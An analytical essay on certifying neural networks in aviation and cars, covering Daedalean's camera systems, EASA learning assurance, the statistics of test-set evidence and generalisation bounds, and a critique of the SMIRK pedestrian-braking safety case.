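The published accounts come from Collins staff and their co-authors. They omit the text of the issue paper, the size of the network, its inputs, the number of test cases and the accuracy that the FAA accepted, which limits how much others can learn from them. It is also unclear from them whether Collins used the old algorithm as its oracle, although that would have been the obvious choice. An agreed means of compliance is not an approval of a finished product, and no certified product containing the network,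 or later agreement of this kind, appears to have been announced.

The agreement also leaves the harder objectives untested, because at Level D the FAA could accept test results without deciding whether they can replace a design review. Cofer argues that simple networks could be approved at higher levels, even Level A, if they have a few well-defined inputs with known limits. The applicant would then need a full process for data and training, and would have to justify that the network has no unintended behaviour, using proofs, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. ACAS Xu shows that each of these is feasible for five inputs.

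### Why camera images are different

Dense testing requires enough test points to fill the input space. An ACAS Xu table covers its range with 90 million states. The sign classifier takes colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, and with 256 levels for each colour, the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but nobody can say exactly which ones a camera could produce, so testers can't test only those.

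A proof about a network needs a precise description of the inputs it covers. Engineers can write "the intruder is directly behind" as a range of angles, but they have no formula for "the picture shows a runway", and if they had one, they could use it instead of the network. They can still check whether the network's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly, which is why most of the image benchmarks at VNN-COMP test this property.

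One benchmark uses a few meaningful inputs to verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers put a second network in front of the first, which generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent variations in the surroundings. A verifier can treat the two networks as one and check the steering over a whole range of positions. The result holds for every image that the second network can generate. Checking whether a real camera would produce the same images still requires collecting real images and testing with them.

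## Daedalean's camera systems and the statistics of test sets

Daedalean, a Zurich company that builds autonomous flight software, works with camera images, which ACAS Xu does not use and for which nobody can calculate the right answer. It has developed two systems while regulators observed. One finds the runway and guides a small aircraft towards it, and the other spots nearby aircraft and alerts the pilot. The case for both depends on their measured performance on images, and therefore on how much a set of images can prove.

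### Where learning assurance came from

EASA and Daedalean ran their first joint project from July 2019 to March 2020. During the project, EASA published a roadmap for artificial intelligence that listed learning assurance among the building blocks of trustworthy AI. Learning assurance extends the planned checks of design assurance to data and training, where a network's errors arise. EASA published the project's report in 2020, using the landing system as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), first written in 2021, covered the traffic detector and how to move a network from the training computers to the aircraft.

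The first report introduced the W-shaped process. Aircraft developers usually draw their work as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and verification going up the right. The W has a second dip because a network exists first on the computers that train it and then on the aircraft's hardware.

1. Engineers write requirements for the network, including the conditions in which it must work.
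2. They collect and label images and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the candidate designs, the measures of performance and the target scores before training starts.
4. They train networks and compare them on the validation sets, without access to the test set.
5. They run the chosen network on the test set and study its failures.
6. They convert it for the aircraft's computer, which may involve rounding or removing weights.
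7. They repeat the performance checks on the converted network.
8. Somebody independent confirms that the test data stayed out of training and that the data match the requirements.
9. Engineers verify the requirements of the whole system in the conventional way.

People can review the plans, data and records from each of these steps, but only steps 5 and 7 produce evidence about what the weights do, and both consist of running the network on examples. Relying on that evidence therefore requires a reason to believe that good results on those examples will carry over to new ones. In slides on the first report, EASA called a guarantee of generalisation a crucial characteristic of learning assurance.

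### A runway in six numbers

The FAA then sponsored a trial of the whole process on the landing system, described in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). A forward-facing camera takes six images a second, and one network finds the runways in each image. After the pilot picks a runway, the software crops the image around it, resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to a second network, which describes the runway's shape in six numbers. Three of them give the point where the runway's two sides would meet if extended, and the distance from that point to the near end of the runway. Ordinary software looks up the runway's width in a database and calculates the aircraft's position from the geometry. A filter smooths the result from one image to the next.

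This design lets the pilot check the position. The display uses the six numbers to draw the runway's outline over the camera picture. If the outline fits the runway and the width in the database is right, the position is right, however the network arrived at it. The fully autonomous version that Balduzzi and colleagues also consider lacks this check.

The second network consists of four networks of the same design, each with about 2.25 million weights. They start training from different random weights, and the system averages their outputs and treats disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar input. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that such networks may share failure modes. These four share a design and a training set, so they are less likely to fail independently than the two networks in the runway sign classifier.

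Under the sample requirements, the network "shall identify runways" within given ranges of distance, angle, brightness, sharpness and contrast. The requirements permit no error rate, so a single missed runway within those ranges violates them if they are read literally.

The team used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and about 30,000 synthetic ones. Labelling a real image takes a trained person roughly 20 seconds, or more than 1,100 hours for the collection. The developers inspect a random sample of each labelled batch and may accept or reject the batch, but may not correct it. Each file records digital fingerprints of the files used to make it, so an auditor can trace a trained network back to the flights that supplied its images. These records make the data thoroughly traceable, but they don't do the same for the network's weights.

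### Familiar and unfamiliar runways

Balduzzi and colleagues measured errors on six validation sets of about 2,000 images each. The table gives the results for one of the six numbers, the distance from the meeting point to the near end of the runway. The last column shows how often the error was smaller than the network's estimated standard deviation, which should be about 68 per cent of the time if the network's uncertainty estimates are correct.

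| Validation set | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded by 1 image in 20 (pixels) | Errors within one reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random images from the same approaches as the training data** | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| **Synthetic images** | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| **Separate approaches, Buochs (Switzerland)** | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| **Separate approaches, Florida** | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
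| **Separate approaches, Brno (Czech Republic)** | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| **Runways left out of training altogether** | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error on new runways is eleven times the error on random images from familiar approaches. Some images in the random set were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so that set mostly measures memory. The runway sign team's random split had the same weakness, and the table shows how much such a split can hide. The network was also most overconfident on the new runways, where it was least accurate. (The figures come from partway through training, so the finished network may have done better.)

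There is no score on a true test set because Balduzzi and colleagues left the test set out of the project. The system was still being designed, and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money, so they used a substitute at that step.

They did fly the system. On 31 March 2021, with FAA staff on board, a Cessna 182 made eighteen approaches in Florida. AVweb (2022) summarised the performance as robust, but the details are more mixed:

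| Runway | Training approaches flown there beforehand | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sebastian, runway 10** | 25 | 4 | Good guidance, with brief losses of the runway during deliberately sharp turns |
| **Vero Beach, runway 12L** | None | 4 | Good on two, no guidance on two |
| **Vero Beach, runway 12R** | None | 3 | Good, despite severe glare |
| **Sebastian, runway 23** | 2 | 7 | Useful guidance, starting later as the light faded |

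On the two failed approaches, a parallel runway came into view first and the system could not identify the right one. Its estimated uncertainty was too high, so it gave no guidance, which is how a pilot's aid should fail. Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The monitor meant to reject unfamiliar images was unfinished and switched off that day. FAA pilots also reported that in the evening they could see a runway that the system missed, although some of that flying was in light below the system's stated limits. On another approach, the guidance put the aircraft slightly too close and too low because the database had the wrong runway width, an error that testing the network alone would not have found.

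### The traffic detector's long certification

The traffic detector is closer to being a product. Cima and colleagues describe how it divides each camera image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A network draws a box around each aircraft it finds and assigns it a category and a confidence. Conventional software links the boxes from one image to the next and drops those that don't persist. Daedalean is seeking approval for an aeroplane version, PilotEye, and a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. According to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025), both are to meet Level C, which, unlike Level D, requires the applicant to address low-level requirements.

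*Sylvain Alarie, vice president of engineering, Daedalean*, an interview by Sampson, outlines the audits. The authorities look first at the plans, then at the requirements and design, then at about three-quarters of the verification results, and finally at the finished work. Verification covers the model, the software and the hardware separately, and Daedalean must show that the images used for verification are independent of those used for training. Alarie also said that Daedalean co-wrote much of EASA's guidance on learning assurance. Regulators need such help with a new technology, but it means the first applicant helped write the criteria for judging its own product.

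Avidyne, Daedalean's American partner, applied for PilotEye's approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that the company expected certification by the end of 2024 or early 2025. By mid-2025, the forecast was the end of that year. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that the product had passed two of the four audits and that the third had begun in summer 2025. The drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 and said that the civil aviation work would continue (Destinus, 2026). Neither authority nor the company appears to have announced a certification by early December 2026, so it is still unknown whether this evidence satisfies an authority at Level C.

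### What a test without failures proves

Suppose that a network fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in service, and that a tester draws n of those inputs independently. The chance that the network passes all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean result would have been a surprise, and the tester can rule out p with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is where the chance equals 5 per cent:

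```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) = -2.996
p ≈ 3/n            (because ln(1 - p) ≈ -p when p is small)
```

The sign classifier's collection had 552 images, 48 of them showing snow. The table shows what various clean results could prove if every image had been an independent test:

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate still credible |
|---|---|
| **11 (average for one combination of airport, weather and time of day)** | 24% |
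| **18 (the number of approaches in the Florida trial)** | 15% |
| **48 (snow)** | 6.1% |
| **552 (the whole collection)** | 0.54% |
| **300,000** | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

A network that misses one snowy sign in 17 could still make no errors on 48 snowy test images. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 images. At 20 seconds each, people could label them in under 1,700 hours, which a company could afford.

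Passing the test is harder than labelling the images for it. A network with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 images has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and one with a tenth of that rate still fails the test about a quarter of the time. If the developers allow for one failure, they need about 474,000 images. They must decide this before testing, because a team that keeps adding images until the result looks good no longer has 95 per cent confidence.

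### When the network makes some mistakes

Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how far a measured error rate is likely to fall below the true one. Let x be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and let e be the margin between the true and measured rates.

```
chance(true rate - measured rate >= e)
    <= exp(-t*n*e) × [average of exp(t*(p - x))]^n     for any t > 0
    <= exp(-t*n*e) × exp(n*t²/8)
     = exp(-2*n*e²)                                    choosing t = 4e
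```

The first step uses the fact that a positive quantity can exceed k times its average at most 1/k of the time. The second uses the fact that p − x varies over a range of only 1, which limits how large the average can be. The last picks the value of t that gives the tightest result. Setting the answer to 5 per cent gives the margin:

```
e = √( ln(20) / (2n) ) ≈ 1.22 / √n
```

The margin is 17.7 percentage points for 48 images and 5.2 for 552. If a network got 5 of the 552 wrong, its measured error rate would be 0.9 per cent, but its true rate could be as high as 6.1 per cent by Hoeffding's inequality. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.9 per cent. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it does not shrink when failures are rare. Reducing it to one in 100,000 would take 15 billion images, compared with the 300,000 clean ones above. Testers who count passes and failures should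 therefore use the exact method. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between a predicted box and the true one.

Both methods require the developers to choose the network before they look at the test results. If they try 20 networks on the same images and keep one that passes, they must divide the 5 per cent by 20, and the limit for a test with no failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Both methods also assume that the test images show each condition as often as the aircraft will meet it. A team that collects extra snow images for coverage must estimate the failure rate separately for each kind of weather and then weight the results.

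### Images, approaches and flight hours

The 300,000 images must also be independent, and video doesn't supply independent images. An approach lasts about 90 seconds, so a camera taking six images a second records 540 of them. They show the same runway in the same weather, and if the network copes with one it will probably cope with the next. Statisticians allow for this with a correction:

```
effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m - 1) × r)
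```

Here m is the number of images per approach, and r is the correlation between failures on two images from the same approach. If we assume, for illustration, that r is 0.1, 540 images from one approach are equivalent to about ten independent ones. A collection of 200,000 images would then be equivalent to about 3,600, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures would rise from 0.0015 to 0.08 per cent. If each approach passes or fails as a whole, the collection is equivalent to only about 370 independent tests.

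The sample size for a claim about airports the system has never visited is the number of airports tested, which is 14. Even if the landing system had worked perfectly at 14 randomly chosen airports, it could still fail at 19 per cent of the others. The errors on excluded runways suggest that counting airports is the right approach. More images from the same runways would do very little to lower the 19 per cent figure.

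Aviation also measures failures per flight hour, and a low failure rate per image can be a high rate per hour. Six images a second make 21,600 an hour, so a network that fails on one image in 100,000 fails about once every 4.6 hours on average. The traffic detector has more chances to fail because each image of 4,290 by 2,800 pixels needs at least 54 tiles, or about 1.2 million tiles an hour at the same rate. One false alarm per 100,000 tiles would mean about 12 an hour.

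The tracking software removes many of these errors because it compares each image with its neighbours and usually rejects a single bad one. But it misses a persistent error, like the river with two bridges, which looks the same from one image to the next. Correlation between images therefore reduces the value of the test set and weakens the filter. However, it also means that a long run of bad images may amount to only one failure in flight. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore include the time dependence of errors in their safety assessment.

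A safety assessment typically allows a failure with major effects, the category behind Level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours. If every bad image caused such a failure, showing that a model meets this limit would require an error-free test on about 6.5 billion independent images, which would take one person about 4,100 years to label without a break. Counting failures of the whole system per hour makes more sense, and requires 300,000 hours of representative flying without a failure. A hundred aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year would take three years to accumulate those hours.

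### Bounds that don't need a test set

Generalisation bounds are meant to provide a guarantee using only the training images, so developers wouldn't have to hold any back for testing. In the general form given by Balduzzi and colleagues, the error on new inputs exceeds the error on the training data by less than a stated margin, with high probability, and this margin shrinks as the training set grows.

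The difficulty is the one that arises from trying 20 networks and keeping the best, on a vastly larger scale. Training picks the weights because they do well on the training images, so the correction has to cover every network that training could have produced. Each of the four landing networks has 2.25 million weights. If each weight takes up 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 72 million possible networks. With 200,000 independent images, Hoeffding's margin becomes:

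```
e = √( (72,000,000 × ln(2) + ln(20)) / (2 × 200,000) ) ≈ 11
```

The true error rate is at most 1,100 percentage points above the measured one, a bound that is correct but useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 250 billion images.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a less wasteful way to count. Many settings of the weights give the same answers, so what matters is how many different sets of answers a family of models can give. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a page have a VC dimension of 3: a line can separate three points (not in a row) into any two groups, but no four points allow this. For a family with VC dimension d, a standard bound at 95 per cent confidence is:

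```
margin = √( (d × (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(80)) / n )
```

The VC dimension of a network with several layers is typically at least as large as its number of weights. If the VC dimension d is 2.25 million, a margin of 10 percentage points requires nearly two billion images. The bound is this loose because it must hold for every network in the family, including one that has memorised its training images and learned nothing else. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that such networks exist by training ordinary image networks to fit labels assigned at random.

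PAC-Bayes bounds count only the distance that training actually moved the network. Before seeing the data, the engineers write down a probability distribution over possible weights. After training, they describe a second distribution, a cloud around the trained weights. The margin depends on how much information separates the two, a quantity known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL):

```
margin = √( (KL + ln(2√n / 0.05)) / (2n) )
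```

With 200,000 images, a margin of one percentage point allows a KL of about 30, or 44 bits. A margin of ten points allows about 5,800 bits. Storing one of the landing networks takes 72 million bits, so the cloud has to be very wide or the first guess very good. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy optimised the cloud for a small network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. They proved an error rate of at most 16 per cent, when the rate on test images was about 3 per cent. This greatly improved on earlier bounds for such networks, which had exceeded 100 per cent. But the result applies to the average error rate of networks drawn at random from the cloud, not to a single network with frozen weights, which is what an aircraft carries.

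EASA's MLEAP project (Machine Learning Application Approval), which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis completed in 2024, examined generalisation as one of its three main topics. It found that the available bounds were generally too loose to give useful guarantees for deep networks, which leaves evaluation on separate, representative data as the practical method. The images in a test set had no influence on the weights, so the number of weights doesn't enter the calculation, and 300,000 clean results mean the same for a network of any size.

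### Failures too rare to find by testing

Testing becomes impractical for failures that could be catastrophic. The usual target for these in large aircraft is one per billion flight hours, and a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets it. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers. Butler and Finelli (1993) made the same argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

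They also considered ways around it. Developers can extrapolate from the rate at which they find and fix errors, but they would have to extrapolate far beyond the data. They can also use N-version programming, but showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates takes as much testing as showing the reliability directly. The runway sign classifier's developers would face this problem if they claimed a very low failure rate for its two networks together.

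Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. Suppose an engineer considers every failure rate equally plausible, then watches a program run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then exactly one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify even odds for the next thousand and very little confidence about the next million. An engineer who finishes the test believing that the program fails once per billion hours must have nearly believed it beforehand.

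That belief has to come from elsewhere, such as a proof, a simple design or long experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that these sources could provide enough of it for complex software. Proofs can provide part of it for networks like those in ACAS Xu, but not for networks that process camera images, which aren't simple in design either.

### The reply that DO-178C asks for no failure rate

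A defender of test data can answer that this sets the wrong standard. DO-178C assigns software an assurance level but no failure rate. Level A software flies every day, though nobody has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours. When a reviewer accepts a low-level requirement as accurate, nobody asks how many errors that reviewer tends to miss. A test set therefore only has to be as convincing as the review it replaces, and a few thousand well-chosen images might be enough.

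This reply is right about the standard, and it means that an applicant doesn't need billions of images to meet a software objective. But it also means that the score does not measure safety in service. An applicant who relies on this reply can present 99 per cent on a test set as a sign that training went well, but not as proof that failures will be rare enough.

DO-178C can do without a failure rate because it relies on reviewers to find and remove the causes of failure. Reviewers cannot read a neural network's design in this way, so an applicant who also has no failure rate is left with evidence that people collected the data carefully, kept the test images separate and recorded what they did. Learning assurance organises that evidence well, but the evidence is more about the developers' work than about the network.

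The failure rate also matters in the aircraft's safety assessment. Engineers treat conventional software as free of known errors, but a network with a measured error of 1 per cent will certainly fail, so they have to work out what happens when it does. Balduzzi and colleagues draw fault trees for events such as wrong guidance with no warning, and they analyse the probabilities of missed and false runways. Any number from the test set used in that analysis is subject to the limits on sample size. An applicant who gives the safety assessor a failure rate can't tell the software assessor that none is needed.

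The number of test encounters needed depends on what the detector is used for. For a traffic alert that supplements a pilot's own lookout, finding 95 per cent of aircraft might be a benefit, and 59 independent encounters without a miss are enough to show it. If the same detector has to steer an aircraft with no pilot, the acceptable miss rate may be thousands or millions of times lower, and the number of encounters needed grows in proportion.

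## SMIRK: a complete safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

Outsiders can see only part of Daedalean's evidence. The developers of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars, published the code, the trained network, 185 gigabytes of images and the complete safety case, so anyone can check each link between a hazard and a test result. SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs only in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* how they built it and why they consider its network safe.

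### How SMIRK decides to brake

1. The radar reports an object ahead. If the car would hit it within 4 seconds at the current speeds, the software passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector.
2. The detector, a network called YOLOv5s with about 7.5 million weights, draws a box around any pedestrian it finds.
3. An anomaly detector checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. It is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses a picture into 1,024 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. It rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error marks an anomaly.
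4. A few ordinary rules remove absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the object passes every check, SMIRK brakes at full force.

Once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. The driver then has to brake.

The team kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

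### The six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's safety case is a structured argument like the one ISO/PAS 8800 requires. It follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with an argument template for the developers to fill in, and together the stages involve 34 documents, data sets and sets of results.

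| Stage | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|
| **1. Scoping** | Identified the hazards in a workshop and decided which safety requirements the network must meet |
| **2. Safety requirements** | Wrote two safety requirements for the network, then six for performance and four for robustness |
| **3. Data** | Wrote 20 data requirements, generated three data sets and checked them |
| **4. Model learning** | Trained the detector, chose its confidence threshold and tested it on images kept out of training |
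| **5. Verification** | Had engineers from another company test the detector on images that had played no part in its development |
| **6. Deployment** | Ran the whole system through 38 simulated encounters and recorded its known errors |

If a model fails at stage 5, the developers go back to collect more data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirements.

### From a missed pedestrian to a 7 per cent limit

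The workshop found two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. That can be fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

The first hazard leads to a test result through these steps:

- **System requirement:** SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
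- **Network requirement:** The network identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds.
- **Performance requirement:** It misses no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- **Data requirement:** The images show every type of pedestrian found in the operational design domain.
- **Data:** Eight characters from the simulator's catalogue each walk or run through 616 scripted scenarios.
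- **Test result:** SMIRK missed 3.2 per cent.

The argument is weakest between the second step and the third, where "all valid scenarios" becomes 93 per cent of pedestrians. A related requirement calls for 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, a figure that Borg and colleagues took from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. They report that their tests confirmed this figure for SMIRK. But Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to derive the acceptable risk from an existing system, a standard or the judgment of people who know the setting. Neither 93 nor 7 per cent follows from the severity of the hazard.

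### Results against the limits

The runway sign team had shuffled views of the same sign into both training and test sets. The SMIRK team avoided this by giving each data set its own characters. The team also included simple shapes, which the car should not brake for.

| Data set | Characters | Shapes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder | Training images, plus 27,843 for tuning |
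| **Internal test** | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone | 139,526 |
| **Verification** | Woman in business clothes, boy, male road worker | Cube, pyramid | 208,884 |

The verification results for four of the six performance requirements were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrians identified within 80 m** | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
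| **Pedestrians missed within 50 m** | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| **False positives per image within 80 m** | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| **Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m** | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK met the other two easily. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and it handled even the slowest image in about 52 milliseconds, against a limit of 100. (The first row of the table understates the detector. The team divided by all the images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3 per cent.)

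The pedestrian detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives. The team had set its confidence threshold to meet the limit on the development images, where the only shape was a cylinder. The detector then mistook cones and spheres for pedestrians in the internal test, and did the same with pyramids in verification. The anomaly detector rejected all the shapes and brought the false-positive rate well below the limit.

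Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets every requirement, but it fails the one in the last row. That row requires 99 per cent of five-image runs to contain no more than one miss, which allows 1 per cent to fail. The paper instead compares the results with a limit of 3 per cent and gives no reason for the change. The misses also cluster. If they had been independent, the same number would have caused only about 0.4 per cent of the runs to fail.

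### The road worker

Borg and colleagues also report results for eight slices of the data set, each made up of examples that share a feature. The miss rates below are calculated from their counts. The slices for speed, sex and age include pedestrians up to 100 metres away.

| Slice | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Closer than 50 m** | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| **50 to 80 m** | 0.1% | 0.1% |
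| **Running** | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| **Walking** | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| **Partly outside the picture** | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| **Men** | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| **Women** | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Children** | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The paper identifies children as the most troublesome slice. Nearly all the children SMIRK missed were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover. At closer range, SMIRK met the limits for children.

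The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of men. The only man in the verification data is the road worker, so the slice for men covers just one character and his clothes. All the characters walked through the same scenarios, so each should account for about a third of the pedestrian images within 50 metres, or roughly 29,000. SMIRK therefore missed the road worker in nearly 9 per cent of his images within that range, above the 7 per cent limit. The overall figure is only 3.2 per cent because SMIRK missed the other two characters much less often.

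The limit doesn't explicitly apply to each type of pedestrian. But Borg and colleagues applied it separately to children to show that children were safe, and a robustness requirement obliges SMIRK to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. A car on a country road can also expect to meet road workers.

The reduction in false positives didn't justify the extra misses, even though a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can't prevent ghost braking. The anomaly detector removed 307 false positives within 80 metres, but about half of the original false positives were badly placed boxes around children, for whom braking would have been right. In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked for the road worker every time, but he appeared in only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios and four variations of them. Eight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent.

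A smaller group of 1,031 images shows pedestrians partly outside the frame. Borg and colleagues call these pedestrians occluded and list them among SMIRK's known weaknesses. They were entering or leaving the camera's view, so the results for this group don't measure how well SMIRK detects a child stepping out from behind a parked car.

### Where the trace stops

An engineer can trace SMIRK's failures to detect the road worker to a probable gap in the training data. Nearly all of them appear only when the anomaly detector is on, and the training data contain no road worker. This suggests that the autoencoder reconstructs his clothes poorly and that adding road workers to the training images would help.

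The trace ends at the training images. No group of weights in the autoencoder represents clothing, so the engineer can't read the weights to confirm this explanation or edit them to correct the fault. Retraining SMIRK could change every weight, so the team would have to repeat all the tests. The team would also need a new character for verification, because the road worker would no longer be unfamiliar, and the catalogue has only eight characters.

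Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson advise in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* that a result showing a violated requirement should give developers enough information to fix the underlying cause. SMIRK's results give developers enough information to improve the data, but developers still have to find out by trial and error how the improved data affects the network.

Traceability between requirements and data works in the ordinary way, and people can find mistakes in it. SMIRK has two that a reviewer could correct in minutes. Its matrix, which links performance and safety requirements to data requirements, omits the data requirement for examples without pedestrians. Its list of slices links partly visible pedestrians to the requirement about camera angles instead of the one about partial views.

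### People who review the data

Because nobody can review the weights, people following AMLAS check whether the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, automotive specialists from the partner organisations held two formal inspections, one of the system requirements and one of the data specification. Each reviewer first read the document alone from an assigned perspective, then the group compared findings. Reviewers who had raised a problem later checked the correction.

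The team used the overlap between reviewers to estimate how many problems they had missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, and 10 of these were found by both. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems, so they may have found half of all the problems, which would make 30 in total. Together the two reviewers found 25, so about five remain.

The inspection of the system requirements was useful because human reviewers identified the right concern before anyone had tested for it. They added requirements that SMIRK identify pedestrians regardless of size and regardless of appearance, and the road worker case calls into question whether it meets the appearance requirement.

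Scripts then checked that boxes lay inside the image, that pedestrians appeared at all the required distances and that colours matched daylight. The team also compared the mix of pedestrians with Swedish statistics. Children made up 12.5 per cent of SMIRK's characters, close to their 12 per cent share of deaths, although children and young adults make up 27 per cent of pedestrians in accidents. But this comparison covers the three data sets together, whereas Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to validate each one, and the training images include no children. With eight characters, the team could not both show every type of pedestrian in training and keep some types for testing.

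Even a perfect review would support only a limited claim. Hawkins and colleagues accept that good data can't guarantee a safe model and ask developers to argue only that the data make a safe model possible.

### Sampling inspection and label errors

Reviewers can check accuracy more directly than any other property, by looking at an image and its label. They can't look at every image in a large collection, so they inspect a random sample from each batch, as Daedalean's developers do, and accept or reject the whole batch based on that sample.

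Suppose a batch contains 10,000 labelled images. A reviewer checks 200 and accepts the batch if no more than two labels are wrong:

| Wrong labels in the batch | Chance that the reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|
| **0.5% (50 images)** | 92% |
| **1% (100 images)** | 68% |
| **3.3% (330 images)** | 4% |

This plan catches a carelessly labelled batch almost every time, but it passes most batches with 100 wrong labels. It also depends on the reviewer recognising every error. If the labelling instructions are wrong about cyclists pushing their bicycles, a reviewer who follows the same instructions will approve the mistakes. A sample also can't show that the collection is missing a type of pedestrian.

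The 3.3 per cent in the last row comes from real test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular data sets and had people check them. They estimate that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. Correcting the errors did not change how models ranked in the benchmarks.

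That is reassuring for a developer choosing between several models, but a safety requirement sets a fixed limit. With 3.3 per cent of labels wrong, a perfect detector could appear to fail 3.3 per cent of its tests. That would use up almost half of SMIRK's 7 per cent allowance for missed pedestrians and could be 33 times its limit on false positives. Wrong labels can also hide failures, because a network trained on the same mistakes may repeat them in the test and be marked correct.

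More careful labelling can reduce a model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model's errors fell by 30 per cent when specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

SMIRK has few such errors because the simulator identifies which pixels belong to the pedestrian. But a label that matches those pixels exactly can still be a poor one. In one image, the ground-truth box appears to be much too large because of a single pixel below the pedestrian's visible arm. The detector drew a smaller box around the part that a person would notice, and the test counted it as a false positive.

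### What the simulator leaves out

The simulated images have exact labels but lack realism. The scenes barely vary apart from moving clouds, and nothing appears in them unless a script puts it there. SMIRK's detector had to ignore only five geometric shapes, rather than the postboxes, dogs and shadows a real detector would encounter. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this particularly limits the examples without pedestrians, and they consider the right requirements for such examples an open question. All the pedestrians also share one radar signature, and the car stood still while the team collected the images.

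The team replies that interest in combining synthetic and real images is growing, and that its requirements would probably carry over to a real car, although the data and deployment work would change the most. It also warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Members of the team had earlier found that very similar tests could give considerably different results in two simulators, so a result from one simulator is weak evidence even about another.

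Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the operational design domain small so that they could finish a complete safety case. They stress how large the case became even for one pedestrian on an empty road in sunshine. They also argue that their industrial partners found the work relevant. That supports SMIRK as an example of the method, but it doesn't show that the method would work in a city, where there are many more combinations of people, vehicles and weather.

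Even this small domain was too large for the simulated drives to cover. The team divided the pedestrian scenarios into 2,430 combinations and chose 25 that were supposed to include every pair of conditions. But six characters and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one. The 25 scenarios cover 21. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it ended in a collision at almost full speed. SMIRK still passed, because it had started to brake as soon as the radar issued an alert.

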